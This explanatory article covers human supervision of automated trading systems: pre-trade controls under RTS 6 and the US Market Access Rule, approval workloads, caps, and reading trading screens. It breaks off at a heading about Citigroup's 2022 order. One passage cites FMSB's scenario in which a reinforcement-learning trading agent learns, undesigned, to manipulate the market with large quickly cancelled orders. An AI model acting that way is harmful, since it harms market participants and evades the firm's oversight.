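# How People Supervise Automated Trading Systems and Learn to Read Their Outputs

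## What automated trading systems do and where people supervise them

An automated trading system is software that decides at least one feature of an order to buy or sell, such as its timing, price or size, and sends the order to market. Banks use these systems to quote currency prices to clients. Fund managers use them to buy large blocks of shares without driving up the price, and private customers use simpler ones through their brokers. Trading without any algorithm is now the exception among professionals, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator.

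People supervise these systems because software can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices it. An operator is a person who runs or watches a system and can intervene in it. What an operator can achieve depends on the stage an order has reached when they intervene.

### The path of one order

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 100,000 shares at about £20 each. The trade's notional value (quantity times price) is £2 million. If the fund sent the order to the exchange in one piece, it would buy all the shares on offer at the best price and then move on to more expensive ones. So the fund's trader gives the whole trade, called the parent order, to an algorithm that splits it into smaller child orders and sends those to the market.

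A common choice is the VWAP algorithm, named after the volume-weighted average price. That average counts each price in proportion to the number of shares that changed hands at it:

VWAP = (p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ) / (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

Here p is the price of a trade and v is the number of shares in it. If 30,000 shares trade at £20.00, 10,000 at £20.20 and 60,000 at £19.90, the VWAP is £19.96, while the plain average of the three prices is £20.03. To finish close to the day's VWAP, the algorithm spreads the parent order over the day in line with trading volume. If it forecasts that 12% of the day's volume will trade in the first half hour, it tries to buy 12,000 of the 100,000 shares then.

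Each child order starts with market data on current prices, the quantities on offer and recent trades. A model turns the data into a signal, an estimate used in the order decision, such as the volume likely to trade in the next ten minutes. The system then makes that decision, for example to buy 400 shares now at no more than £20.02. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a standards body led by market firms, uses VWAP to illustrate a modest role for AI. In its example, AI models forecast price and volume, and ordinary code splits the order and schedules the pieces.

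Before the order leaves the firm, a pre-trade check compares its price, size and value with limits that people set earlier. The check may stop the order (a hard block) or hold it until the trader confirms or cancels it (a soft block). If the order passes, the exchange matches it with a seller's order. The resulting trade is called a fill, and it can be partial, such as 250 of the 400 shares, with the rest still waiting. Each fill changes the fund's position (what it holds) and therefore its exposure (how much it gains or loses when the market moves). Once the fund holds all 100,000 shares, a fall of 10 pence costs it £10,000.

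The new position goes back into the system as an input to the next decision, so an error can multiply. If the algorithm fails to count its own fills, each child order for 400 shares can pass a size check while the total runs far beyond 100,000. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply their limits to the parent order and to each child order, and to check the running total of the child orders.

A bank that streams currency prices to clients uses a system with more layers but the same sequence. In a worked example from FMSB, the inputs include news feeds, central bank data and analyst reports as well as prices, and language models turn the text into signals about market mood. Other models predict prices and client interest, compare the bank's positions with the risk it is willing to take, and estimate how far a trade would move the market. Pricing and execution algorithms act on those results.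 Some of them use reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. The last step before the market is again an automated check on position, size and price, which sits outside the AI models so that a faulty model cannot loosen its own limits.

### Approving, watching, or setting rules beforehand

Under the tightest supervision, a person approves every order. For example, a program works out overnight that a fund should sell 3,000 shares of one company and buy 5,000 of another, and in the morning a trader reads the two proposed orders and releases or rejects each. With live monitoring, a trader running the VWAP order follows its progress on a screen and can slow it, pause it or cancel what remains, but does not see the child orders before they go out. Under the loosest supervision, a person only sets the rules beforehand. A private customer might tell the broker's software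 to sell a holding if the price drops to £18, and the software then triggers the sale without anyone watching.

Speed largely determines which of these is possible. A person takes about a quarter of a second to press a button after a light comes on, even with no choice to make. Reading an alert, working out the cause and choosing a response takes at least several seconds, and often minutes. A modern exchange can match an order in well under a thousandth of a second.

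When a person must approve an order, the order waits for them. The delay matters little when the fund has all morning, but a currency quote may be out of date before the trader has finished reading it. The VWAP order is slow enough to watch. Split into pieces of 400 shares, it produces 250 child orders over the London exchange's eight and a half hours, or about one every two minutes. But a desk running 200 such parent orders sends nearly a hundred child orders a minute, so its traders can only follow totals and exceptions. A faulty system that sends 1,000 orders a second will have sent 250 before a person can react, and will send 10,000 in the ten seconds someone spends reading an alert. Someone watching can cut the fault short, but only a limit that software enforces can stop the first orders.

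Language models are slow by this standard. FMSB says that, because of this delay, its example uses them only to produce signals, several steps away from the client.

Most professional desks combine these arrangements. In currency quoting, each quote goes out under rules that people set beforehand, while operators watch the stream of quotes. RTS 6, the EU regulation with detailed rules for investment firms that use trading algorithms, requires real-time monitoring of all algorithmic trading, even when it follows preset rules. UK law has a version of this regulation too.

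Requiring a person to approve a system's recommendations adds delay but very little supervision if that person accepts every one. FMSB describes a pricing tool that searches a bank's emails, call notes and trading records when a client asks for a quote, and may recommend a worse price for a client who has been trading less. The recommendation goes to a sales trader first in some set-ups and straight to the pricing engine in others. FMSB warns that the trader may come to rely on the tool's summaries without applying judgment.

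### Who does the supervising

The trader in charge of an algorithm is the first to watch it. RTS 6 also requires an independent monitor, a person or team from risk management or a separate control function who watches the same system and can challenge the trader. ESMA says that to be independent, the monitor must not report to the trader or take part in the trader's business, and must have the powers and tools to object. The head of the trading desk does not qualify. Responses to an alert range from cancelling some orders to using the kill function, which cancels all unexecuted orders at once.

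The technical support desk keeps the software, data feeds and exchange connections running. Its staff may be the first to know that a price feed has frozen, but they can know why it froze without knowing whether the firm's position has become dangerous. ESMA also does not accept an IT department as the independent monitor, because the department lacks the standing to challenge a trader.

A compliance officer makes sure the firm's trading obeys the law. Under RTS 6, compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work, and must stay in continuous contact with the people who know the technical detail. ESMA concludes from this that the algorithms should be explainable, and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. FMSB expects practical limits on explaining the inner workings of complex models, and would rather firms focus on monitoring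 the models' outputs. The two positions are partly compatible, because a compliance officer can understand what a price forecast is for, and how often it has been wrong, without being able to trace any one forecast to its causes. But a record of past errors builds up only after the system has traded on the forecasts, which is why FMSB relies so heavily on independent limits.

FMSB also wants two named people to be responsible for each market-facing AI strategy, one who owns the code and a business owner who answers for the strategy's use and risk.

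A private customer has none of this structure. The customer chooses the strategy, watches it and decides when to stop it. The broker runs checks, but no colleague has the job of asking whether the strategy still makes sense. The same is true for customers who since 2026 have let AI agents (language-model systems that act on a user's instructions) trade their accounts.

### What EU law counts as algorithmic trading

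A firm's duty to do all this monitoring depends on the definition of *algorithmic trading* in MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services. UK rules use the same test, which is in the handbook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator. A computer algorithm must automatically determine individual parameters of orders, with "limited or no human intervention". These parameters are whether to start the order, its timing, price or quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to trading venues, confirm them, process them without determining any parameter, or handle trades after execution.

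Under ESMA's reading of the second condition, trading is still algorithmic when a trader must click to release every order. A firm could argue that a human intervenes every time, but the click only approves a price, a quantity or a time that the software has already fixed. ESMA places a firm outside the definition only if people determine all the parameters.

Whether ESMA counts a trade as algorithmic can depend on which details of the order the software sets. If software flags a share as underpriced, and the trader decides the quantity and price and places the order, ESMA does not count the trade as algorithmic. If the software also fills in the quantity, and the trader glances at it and clicks to approve, ESMA does. Its reason is that the risk lies in the parameters the algorithm sets, which can be wrong even when a trader has approved them.

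Binding law supports this reading, although one can object that it leaves the words about human intervention with almost no effect. Article 18 of Regulation 2017/565, whose UK text appears in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, treats human intervention as limited or absent wherever an automated system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders according to pre-determined parameters. A firm that relied on its trader's click would therefore risk contradicting that article as well as ESMA's briefing, which is non-binding and which firms can depart from without explaining why. The briefing has no official standing for UK firms, but the law firm Macfarlanes suggests that they may find it helpful as context for the UK's similar rules.

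In practice, then, approval comes on top of the limits, testing and monitoring in RTS 6 and replaces none of them.

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest obligations, short of a ban, on high-risk uses of AI. ESMA states that AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently among them, though the list is reviewed every year. ESMA does not spell out what this means for human oversight, but the Act's structure makes it fairly clear that the oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not bind a firm merely because its trading algorithm uses AI. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, and it addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires those who use such systems to assign competent people to oversee them. A trading firm's duty to have people watching comes from RTS 6, which applies whether or not the algorithm uses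 AI. An AI tool that deals directly with people, such as a chat assistant for private customers, may still fall under the Act's transparency rules.

### How wholesale markets use AI now

FMSB sorts the AI on wholesale desks, where banks and other institutions trade with one another, by how close it is to the market. Support tools are the furthest away; one kind reads a client's typed request and fills in a trade ticket. Input modules, the use practitioners mention most, supply forecasts of price, volume or liquidity to a larger system. AI in the system's own logic is the closest, for example in a router that chooses between exchanges or splits parent orders. In February 2026 FMSB found no market-facing AI that ran with full autonomy and no generative AI in direct trading applications. Human traders kept the final power to intervene, and FMSB did not expect firms to hand supervision to AI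 soon.

This account comes from discussions among FMSB's members, who have an interest in showing that their existing controls suffice, and it contains no counts of firms or systems. FMSB also considers a harder case, in which two dealers use reinforcement-learning agents that adjust bond quotes with little human input. Such an agent might learn to manipulate the market, without anyone having designed it to, by placing large orders and quickly cancelling them to help its other orders fill. FMSB concedes that this much autonomy would make it difficult to say how a firm should test the system under present rules.

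Later reports mostly support the February picture. The best numbers come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the FCA and published on 26 October. Of 196 firms, 105 answered the detailed questions on AI agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those had deployed agents. Some 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2% had broadly autonomous ones. These shares cover every kind of work, and office and coding agents are the most common, so the 46% is weak evidence about trading desks. No more than 9% expected to use agents for sensitive actions such as executing trades or initiating payments, even counting plans for the coming year. The sample includes insurers, and the answers show what firms permit agents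 to do, which may be much less than the models could do.

*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that draws on the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades by itself. Large banks and trading firms have long let algorithms choose prices and times, so the rule presumably covers the choice of what to buy or sell, not the approval of each child order. In *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, Lyudvig (2026) reports that nearly half the capital-markets firms in a survey had generative AI in production, but that its autonomy was limited. Traders interviewed by St. Clair (2026) for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* thought agents that could replace them were a long way off. They expected the risk of rogue agents and the value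 of human relationships to protect their jobs for a while, though they also have a personal interest in that outcome.

The February account may become outdated first in currency trading. *Next-gen FX* (Parsons, 2026) reported in November that Claude and other language models were helping banks build bots that quickly answer clients' requests for quotes. FMSB's description still holds if the models only help write the bots' code, but if they run inside the bots, they are much closer to the client than in FMSB's example.

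Officials and firms doubt that a person can approve everything an agent does. In February 2026, industry participants told the Bank of England that the "human-in-the-loop" model was breaking down as agents moved into core processes, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*. In a June speech to central bankers, *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, questioned whether regulators could rely on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes. She also said that financial rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", as quoted in Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

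## Setting limits and choosing which orders a person must approve

People who cannot approve every order can set limits that determine beforehand which orders the software may send alone, which need a person's approval and which must be blocked. Article 15 of RTS 6, whose UK text appears in *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires firms to run five pre-trade controls on their algorithmic orders.

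### The five controls in RTS 6

A price collar blocks an order whose price is too far from a reference price, such as the last trade price. Suppose the share in the pension fund's order trades at £20, and the firm allows prices within 5% of the last trade. If someone misplaces the decimal point and enters £200, the collar blocks the order. Article 15 requires collars to work over a period of time as well as on each order. Otherwise an algorithm could buy at £20.80, then £21.60, then £22.40, and drive the price up with orders that each pass the check.

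The maximum order volume limits the number of shares in an order. It stops the order if the fund's trader types the trade's value, 2,000,000, into the box for the number of shares. The maximum order value limits the total value of an order, so it can stop one that is too expensive even if the number of shares is ordinary. An order for 50,000 shares costs £20,000 at 40 pence a share but £10 million at £200, so a trader who picks the wrong company can spend far more than intended without typing an unusual quantity.

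A message limit caps how many new orders, changes and cancellations the firm sends to an exchange. It catches software that keeps placing and cancelling the same small order. Such a loop may never produce a fill, so nobody would notice it by looking at the firm's position.

The last control, the throttle on repeated execution, counts how many times a strategy has run. After a set number of runs, the system switches itself off until a designated staff member turns it back on. The throttle is meant to stop loops in which every order looks normal, like the one at Knight Capital in 2012, when software kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled.

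ESMA expects firms to apply these controls to orders of every size and to the quotes that market makers stream. A firm may leave out a control that does not fit its trading, such as a throttle on a strategy that never repeats, but it must justify this in its annual self-assessment. Exchanges also run price collars and limits on value and volume, under the rules in the FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, but ESMA does not let firms rely on those alone. An exchange sets its limits for everyone who trades a share, so they may allow an order that is routine for a large bank but could ruin a small firm.

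Article 15 also requires broader risk limits based on the firm's capital, strategy and experience. Where appropriate, the firm applies them to its exposure to a single client or instrument, or to the exposure of a trader, a desk or the whole firm.

### Who sets the limits and who can lift them

ESMA wants the trading, risk management and compliance departments to set the limits together, with support from IT. Traders know what a normal order looks like in their market, risk managers know how much the firm can afford to lose, and compliance staff know the legal constraints. Traders setting the limits alone would also have a reason to choose ones that never restrict them. A firm that buys its trading software from a vendor remains responsible for the limits, and ESMA expects it to help set them rather than leave that to the vendor.

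Under ESMA's guidance, hard blocks are compulsory and soft blocks are strongly recommended. ESMA does not count a block as hard if a trader or the trading desk can override it, and traders may not avoid a hard block by splitting an order. Both rules apply even if a colleague consents. The limit can be changed only after a thorough review, and risk management and compliance must take part in any change. This strictness makes sense because the person asking for an override often made the mistake and still thinks the order is right.

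Sometimes the firm has a good reason to send a blocked order, for example when a client really does want to sell an unusually large holding. Article 15 allows this only temporarily, for one specific trade, in exceptional circumstances. Risk management must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it.

Soft blocks use lower thresholds and warn both the trader and the staff who monitor trading. ESMA recommends that traders release an order through active input, such as retyping its details, because they can click "OK" out of habit. Retyping gives the trader a second chance to notice an extra zero, but helps much less if the trader has misunderstood the client and types the same wrong number twice. ESMA also wants repeated soft blocks to alert the monitoring staff, since a faulty algorithm may produce a run of odd orders that a trader can explain away one at a time. It accepts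 that some firms let traders set their own soft blocks, provided the firms train them to do it.

The limits on the parent order, on each child order and on their running total catch different faults:

- If the pension fund's trader types 1,000,000 shares instead of 100,000, the algorithm cuts the order into ordinary pieces of 400, and only a limit on the parent order catches the error.
- If the parent order is correct but a slicing fault sends all 100,000 shares at once, the limit on child orders has to stop it.
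- If the algorithm fails to count its own fills, only the running total shows the fault.

Firms must base their limits on data and write down their reasoning. ESMA lists these factors to consider: the type of trading, the instrument, the venue, price levels, liquidity, volatility and the firm's risk tolerance. It also lists the trading signals that feed the algorithm, especially those from AI models, because a signal can lead conventional software to send orders without human intervention.

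Limits also go out of date. After a ten-for-one share split, a £2 million order covers 1,000,000 shares instead of 100,000, so an unchanged volume limit would block a correct order. ESMA sets no fixed interval for resetting limits and says the frequency should depend on how quickly the underlying conditions change. It expects firms to test the controls before first use, after a major change to the software that runs them, and after an incident or market change that may have made them ineffective. It also considers it good practice to test them after every reset.

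Firms should also count how often each control triggers. A limit that rarely or never triggers may be well placed or far too high, and a firm can find out which by testing it with deliberately bad orders. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), from the body that oversees US brokers, suggests scenarios such as a large order in a thinly traded or high-priced security.

ESMA wrote its guidance after reviewing firms' controls in response to the 2022 flash crash in Nordic shares. The crash began with a mistaken basket of orders at Citigroup, and no hard block stopped the whole basket. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that most firms had pre-trade controls, but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust".

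The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) was more favourable. It covered ten UK firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them, but some had not documented who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how they worked. The FCA chose a small sample of specialists and began with the firms' own assessments, so its result is weak evidence about banks. *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the regulator warned wholesale banks about control failures that had led to unintended trading positions. The firms in these reviews mostly had controls, so the more common weakness seems to be in how they set, maintained and understood them.

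### The US Market Access Rule

The US equivalent is Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. It applies to brokers that have direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system, or that give customers this access. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires these brokers to reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders with an erroneous price or size, and orders that look like duplicates.

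RTS 6 is more specific about the tools than the US rule, which names neither message limits nor throttles but does cover errors that build up over a short period. RTS 6 has no separate check for duplicate orders. Article 15 covers only algorithmic trading, while the US rule also covers orders that a person types by hand. However, the US rule applies to securities and leaves out ordinary futures contracts.

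The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) allows a broker to rely on manual checks only if the whole trade is manual, as when a floor broker takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades it in person. If any electronic system helps to execute the order, the check must be automatic and happen before the order is sent. As in the EU, a trader's approval cannot replace this check. The staff also reject "chase and cancel" systems, which let a bad order through and immediately try to cancel it, because the exchange may fill the order first.

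SEC staff leave the amount of a threshold to the broker's business judgment, but the broker must be ready to show why it chose that amount and how it limits the possible loss. A broker may also raise a threshold after it has blocked an order, if the broker follows its procedures and records the reason. This is riskier than the exception in Article 15, because it loosens the limit for later orders too, and somebody has to remember to restore it. FINRA found firms that lacked proper procedures for approving such changes or for ending temporary increases. It recommends a documented process for returning limits to their original values, with regular reviews if the process is automated. FINRA also found firms that had excluded whole types of order from their price checks.

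US and EU rules both place responsibility on the firm that connects to the market. A US broker must keep direct and exclusive control of its financial limits, even if it uses an exchange's software to run them. An EU firm that gives clients direct electronic access must run its own limits on their orders, separate from any the clients have. The US broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. In the EU, RTS 6 requires senior management to approve the firm's annual self-assessment.

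### How many orders one person can approve

Even with automatic limits, someone must decide which orders should wait for a person's approval. Suppose a system sends 2,000 orders in a US trading day of 6.5 hours. If one person approves all of them, an order arrives every 11.7 seconds on average. If the software sends only 2% to that person, 40 orders arrive, or about one every 10 minutes. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of what a reviewer could do in the time available.

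| Share sent to a person | Orders a day | Average gap | Possible review |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 100% | 2,000 | 11.7 seconds | Read the name, direction and size |
| 10% | 200 | about 2 minutes | Compare the order with the current price, the position and the client's instruction |
| 2% | 40 | about 10 minutes | Ask a colleague or the client about anything unusual |
| 0.5% | 10 | 39 minutes | Rework the calculation behind the order |

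A reviewer with 11.7 seconds per order might notice an extra zero but could not find out whether the order made sense. Spending two minutes on each of the 2,000 orders would take almost 67 hours, so the desk would need more than ten people working without a break. One person could check 2% of the orders at that pace in 80 minutes.

These averages don't show that orders bunch together. If ten of the 40 arrive in the first half hour, one every three minutes, and each takes five minutes to review, a queue forms. The tenth order arrives 27 minutes after the first and waits 18 minutes for review, by which time its price may be out of date. The firm therefore has to decide what happens to an order that waits too long.

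Which orders a person reviews matters as much as how many. If the firm holds every order larger than 98% of its past orders, about 2% will wait for a person. This simple rule selects only by size, but a large order in a heavily traded share may be less dangerous than a modest one in a share that hardly trades. FINRA suggests comparing an order with the security's average daily volume and adjusting the controls for special situations, such as share splits and other corporate actions. Human review is most useful when the software lacks relevant facts, for example when a client's instruction is ambiguous. It does not protect against a loop of small orders, since none of them would reach the reviewer.

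### How much a cap can save

Suppose a trading system gets stuck in a loop and sends ten $50,000 buy orders every second. If they all fill and someone stops the system after 60 seconds, the firm has bought 600 × $50,000 = $30 million of shares it did not want. If selling them costs 0.5% of their value, the firm loses $150,000. Each order is too small to trip a typical size limit, and the prices may be normal.

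Now add a hard block that stops the system once its orders reach a total of $5 million. The loop hits that cap after 100 orders, or ten seconds, and the loss falls to $25,000. The general formula is:

loss = c × min(r × v × t, C)

In this formula, r is the number of orders per second, v is the value of each order, t is the time in seconds until someone stops the system, C is the cap, and c is the cost of selling as a share of the value. If the operator takes five minutes instead of one to stop the system, the loss grows to $750,000 without a cap but stays at $25,000 with it, because it no longer depends on how fast a person reacts. A throttle that switched the strategy off after 100 orders would have the same effect here.

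The formula treats the selling cost as fixed, but prices can move while the firm still holds the shares. If prices fall 3% before the firm sells, a $5 million position loses roughly another $150,000. The cap therefore limits the size of the position but doesn't strictly limit the loss. A large position also tends to cost more per dollar to sell, because the sale itself pushes the price down, so the uncapped loss of $150,000 may be too low.

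A cap works only if it counts the right thing:

- **Purchases and sales:** If a faulty algorithm buys and sells by turns, its net position stays near zero while it pays trading costs on every order. A cap on the net position would never trigger, so the firm also needs one on the total value of all orders.
- **Delays in counting:** If the total updates only every five seconds, the loop can send another $2.5 million of orders before the cap takes effect. Article 15 requires firms to include every order in the calculation immediately.
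- **Several exchanges:** Separate $5 million caps on four exchanges would allow $20 million in all. SEC staff accept separate limits if they add up to the overall one, which here would mean $1.25 million for each exchange. FINRA has criticised firms that relied on separate control systems without considering them together.

### Tight limits and loose limits

The $5 million cap would also stop good trades, because a desk that normally trades $40 million a day would reach it well before lunch. The firm could instead allow $5 million a minute, which would still catch the fast loop. But a slower fault that bought $4 million a minute would stay under that limit and could build up $240 million in an hour. The desk therefore needs a short-term cap for fast faults and a higher daily cap for slow ones.

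Blocking an order can also be risky. Suppose a bank has sold $3 million of a currency to a client, and its algorithm tries to buy the same amount to cover the sale. If a limit blocks the purchase, the bank loses money whenever the currency rises. If the limit often interrupts such trades, the trading desk also has a good reason to ask for a higher one.

Tight soft blocks have a different drawback. If the threshold holds 20% of the 2,000 orders instead of 2%, the trader gets 400 warnings a day, or about one a minute. When nearly all of them concern good orders, the trader learns that clicking through is almost always right, and is likely to click through on the rare bad one too. Neither ESMA nor the FCA gives figures on how often traders release orders without reading the warning, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

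To address this risk, FINRA suggests that firms write down the steps for reviewing a held order, train traders in when to release one, and make staff record their reasons. A supervisor then checks separately whether those reasons were appropriate. These records and checks matter because if traders release 199 of 200 held orders, the release rate alone cannot show whether the threshold is too low or the traders have stopped looking. The paperwork is practical only if warnings are rare. At three minutes each, 40 warnings take two hours of a trader's day, while 400 would take 20 hours.

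Loose limits avoid these interruptions but miss common mistakes. An extra zero makes an order ten times too large, so a limit on order value catches that mistake only if the intended order was worth more than a tenth of the limit. If the limit is $2 million and a trader who means to buy $150,000 of shares types an extra zero, the resulting $1.5 million order passes. Lowering the limit to $1 million would catch the error but might also block the desk's largest genuine orders. A soft block that compares each order with the usual size for that client or strategy can catch the error without lowering the limit for everyone.

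For most desks, the best arrangement is probably a hard block just above the largest order they would legitimately send, caps on the total sent per minute and per day, and a soft block that holds few enough orders for someone to read each one. The right numbers depend on the desk's trading. FINRA criticised firms for setting limits that were unreasonable for their business model and for not documenting why they chose them.

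## Reading the live screen: orders, positions and profit

People who decide whether to release a held order, or who watch an algorithm execute an order, rely mainly on numbers on a screen. It may be unclear what unit a number is in, where it came from or how old it is, even when it looks exact. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader relied on a wrong figure that happened to match the right one, and began selling European shares worth thousands of times more than intended. Knowing what each figure measures helps explain how that could happen.

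### Quantity and notional value

An order's quantity is the number of units, such as shares, futures contracts or units of a share index, while its notional value is that number times the price. The two are easy to confuse because both are often long round numbers and screens often show them side by side.

Futures add a third number, the amount that each contract covers. CME Group's *About Contract Notional Value*, a lesson from the US futures exchange operator, defines notional value as the contract unit times the price. A gold contract covers 100 troy ounces, so at $1,000 an ounce its notional value is $100,000. A contract on the S&P 500 share index has a notional value of $50 times the index, or $106,000 when the index is at 2,120. A manager who wants to protect $10 million of US shares against a fall would sell about 94 of these contracts (10,000,000 ÷ 106,000). An operator who looks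 only at the number of contracts could mistake this for a small position.

FIX, the FIX Trading Community's industry standard for order messages, has one field for the number of units and another for a cash amount. An order should normally use only one of them. If it gives a cash amount, the broker converts that into shares. At £20 a share, entering 2,000,000 in the quantity field instead of the cash field turns a £2 million order for 100,000 shares into a £40 million order.

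Mistakes over units also happen outside share trading. In February 2026 an employee of Bithumb, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, entered bitcoin instead of won as the unit while paying out rewards for a promotion. The Korea Times (2026) reports that the exchange credited about 620,000 bitcoins to 249 users and later paid about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) in compensation.

### Filled, open and rejected orders

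While an order is active, its quantities follow a simple rule:

ordered quantity = filled quantity + open quantity

If 40,000 of the pension fund's 100,000 shares have traded, 60,000 are still open. The FIX Trading Community (2023) makes an exception to this subtraction for orders that are no longer active, so if the fund's trader cancels the remainder, the screen can show 40,000 filled and 0 open. Someone who takes "0 open" to mean fully filled would wrongly conclude that the fund owns all 100,000 shares.

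An order's status can mislead too. "Pending Cancel" means only that the broker has received a request to cancel, and the order can still trade. If the order is also partly filled, FIX reports only Pending Cancel, because that status ranks higher. The operator has to check the filled quantity to see that some shares have already traded. A broker can also reverse a fill it reported by mistake, which lowers the filled quantity and raises the open quantity.

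A change to an order's quantity applies to the total, including shares already traded. If 2,000 shares of a 10,000-share order have traded and the trader changes the quantity to 15,000, the new open quantity is 13,000. A trader who wanted to trade 15,000 more shares would end up 2,000 short.

A rejection means that a broker or exchange has refused an order, sometimes after first accepting it. The rejection rate is the number of rejected orders divided by the number sent. A rejected order never trades, but it may still cause harm by leaving another order without its counterpart.

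That happened at Citigroup's London securities firm in May 2018, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks. A client was moving its holdings from another bank, and Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares of one company at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Monitoring staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two, and got an order for 2,000,000 shares into the closing auction. They noticed the rejected sale only after the auction had ended. With no sale to balance it, the purchase pushed up the closing price. The price fell back the next morning, costing the firm $2.7 million.

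The monitoring screen listed alerts without ranking them by size or linking the two halves of the trade. The trader hadn't told the monitoring desk about the trade, so its staff had no reason to look for a second order.

### Exposure and profit

Exposure on a trading screen is usually an amount of money with a plus or minus sign. A positive (long) exposure gains when prices rise, and a negative (short) one gains when they fall. For each position the calculation is:

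exposure = quantity × price × delta

Delta is how much the position's price moves when the underlying asset's price moves by one unit. It is 1 for an ordinary share. An option to buy 10,000 shares priced at £20 each, with a delta of 0.4, has a notional value of £200,000 but an exposure of £80,000.

Net exposure is the sum of all the positions, and people can misread a net exposure of zero as meaning there is no risk. Suppose a desk owns £10 million of bank shares and has sold £10 million of index futures, so its net exposure is zero. If the bank shares fall 3% and the index falls 1%, the desk loses £300,000 on the shares and gains £100,000 on the futures, a net loss of £200,000.

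Profit has two parts. Realised profit is what the firm received for the units it has sold, minus what they cost, after commissions. Unrealised profit is the current market value of the units it still holds, minus their cost. If a desk buys 1,000 shares at £20, sells 400 at £21, and then sees the price drop to £19.50, its realised profit is £400 and its unrealised loss is £300. The trade has made £100 in total, but someone looking only at realised profit would think it had made four times as much.

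Unrealised profit also assumes that the desk could sell everything at the displayed price, which is unlikely for a large holding.

Many screens also show a daily profit, which is the number of shares held times the change in price since yesterday's close. It can be positive on a losing position. If the shares cost £20, closed yesterday at £18 and now trade at £18.50, the screen shows a gain of 50 pence a share today, although the holder has lost £1.50 a share overall.

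Even the written definitions can contain errors. *The P&L in my Account Window does not match the P&L displayed*, a help page from the large US broker Interactive Brokers, defines realised profit as the cost of opening a position minus the cost of closing it. For a share bought at £20 and sold at £21, that formula gives a loss of £1. The terms are almost certainly in the wrong order, since the page also describes realised profit as profit on closed positions, but a customer who copied the formula into a spreadsheet would get the sign wrong.

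### Slippage

Slippage is the gap between the price someone expected and the price they got. Traders usually state it in basis points, or hundredths of a percent:

slippage = 10,000 × side × (average fill price − benchmark price) ÷ benchmark price

Slippage is the fill price minus the expected price, multiplied by side, which is +1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale, so a positive result is always a cost. In a teaching example from Hasbrouck (2018), a buyer who expected to pay $22.00 pays $22.10, and a seller who expected $24.00 gets $23.80. The buyer's slippage is 10 cents a share, or about 45 basis points, and the seller's is 20 cents a share, or about 83 basis points.

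Measured slippage depends heavily on the benchmark. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026) measures it against both the arrival price (the market price when the parent order came in) and the VWAP. Suppose the pension fund's order arrives at £20.00, the day's VWAP is £20.20 and the fund pays £20.22 on average. Slippage is about 10 basis points against the VWAP and 110 against the arrival price. The algorithm has tracked the VWAP closely, as the trader asked, but the fund has paid £22,000 more than the shares would have cost at the arrival price. Someone who sees only the VWAP figure may think the trade was cheap. The fund's own buying may also have helped to raise the VWAP, which would reduce the slippage measured against it.

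Slippage on the filled shares says nothing about the shares still to buy. *Same Book, Different Fills* (2026) uses a measure called implementation shortfall that includes them, by charging the remainder at the price it would cost to complete the order immediately:

shortfall = 10,000 × side × [filled quantity × (average fill price − arrival price) + unfilled quantity × (final price − arrival price)] ÷ (ordered quantity × arrival price)

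Suppose the fund has bought 60,000 shares at an average of £20.02, and the other 40,000 would now cost £20.50 each. Slippage on the filled shares is only 10 basis points, but the shortfall on the whole order is 106 basis points because the unfilled shares have become £20,000 more expensive. An algorithm that buys when the price is low and waits when it is high can therefore show low slippage while the shortfall grows.

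### How old the figures are

The age of a figure is the time since its last update. An operator who ignores a figure's age can mistake a frozen feed for a calm market.

Two parts of one screen can also show data of different ages. According to Interactive Brokers' *Profit And Loss (P&L)*, the unrealised profit in the broker's account window updates when the instrument trades, or every three minutes if it doesn't. The portfolio window updates the profit data for each position about once a second. The two windows also use different sources and reset their totals on different schedules, so their figures sometimes differ even when nothing is wrong.

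A profit figure that changes every second can still be based on an old price. Interactive Brokers' profit display uses the previous day's close until New York opens at 9.30 in the morning. If a customer's shares fall sharply on overnight news, the profit figure may not show it until then.

When there is no value to show, Interactive Brokers leaves the cell empty, while Citigroup's software filled it in with −1.

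### Citigroup's order of 2 May 2022

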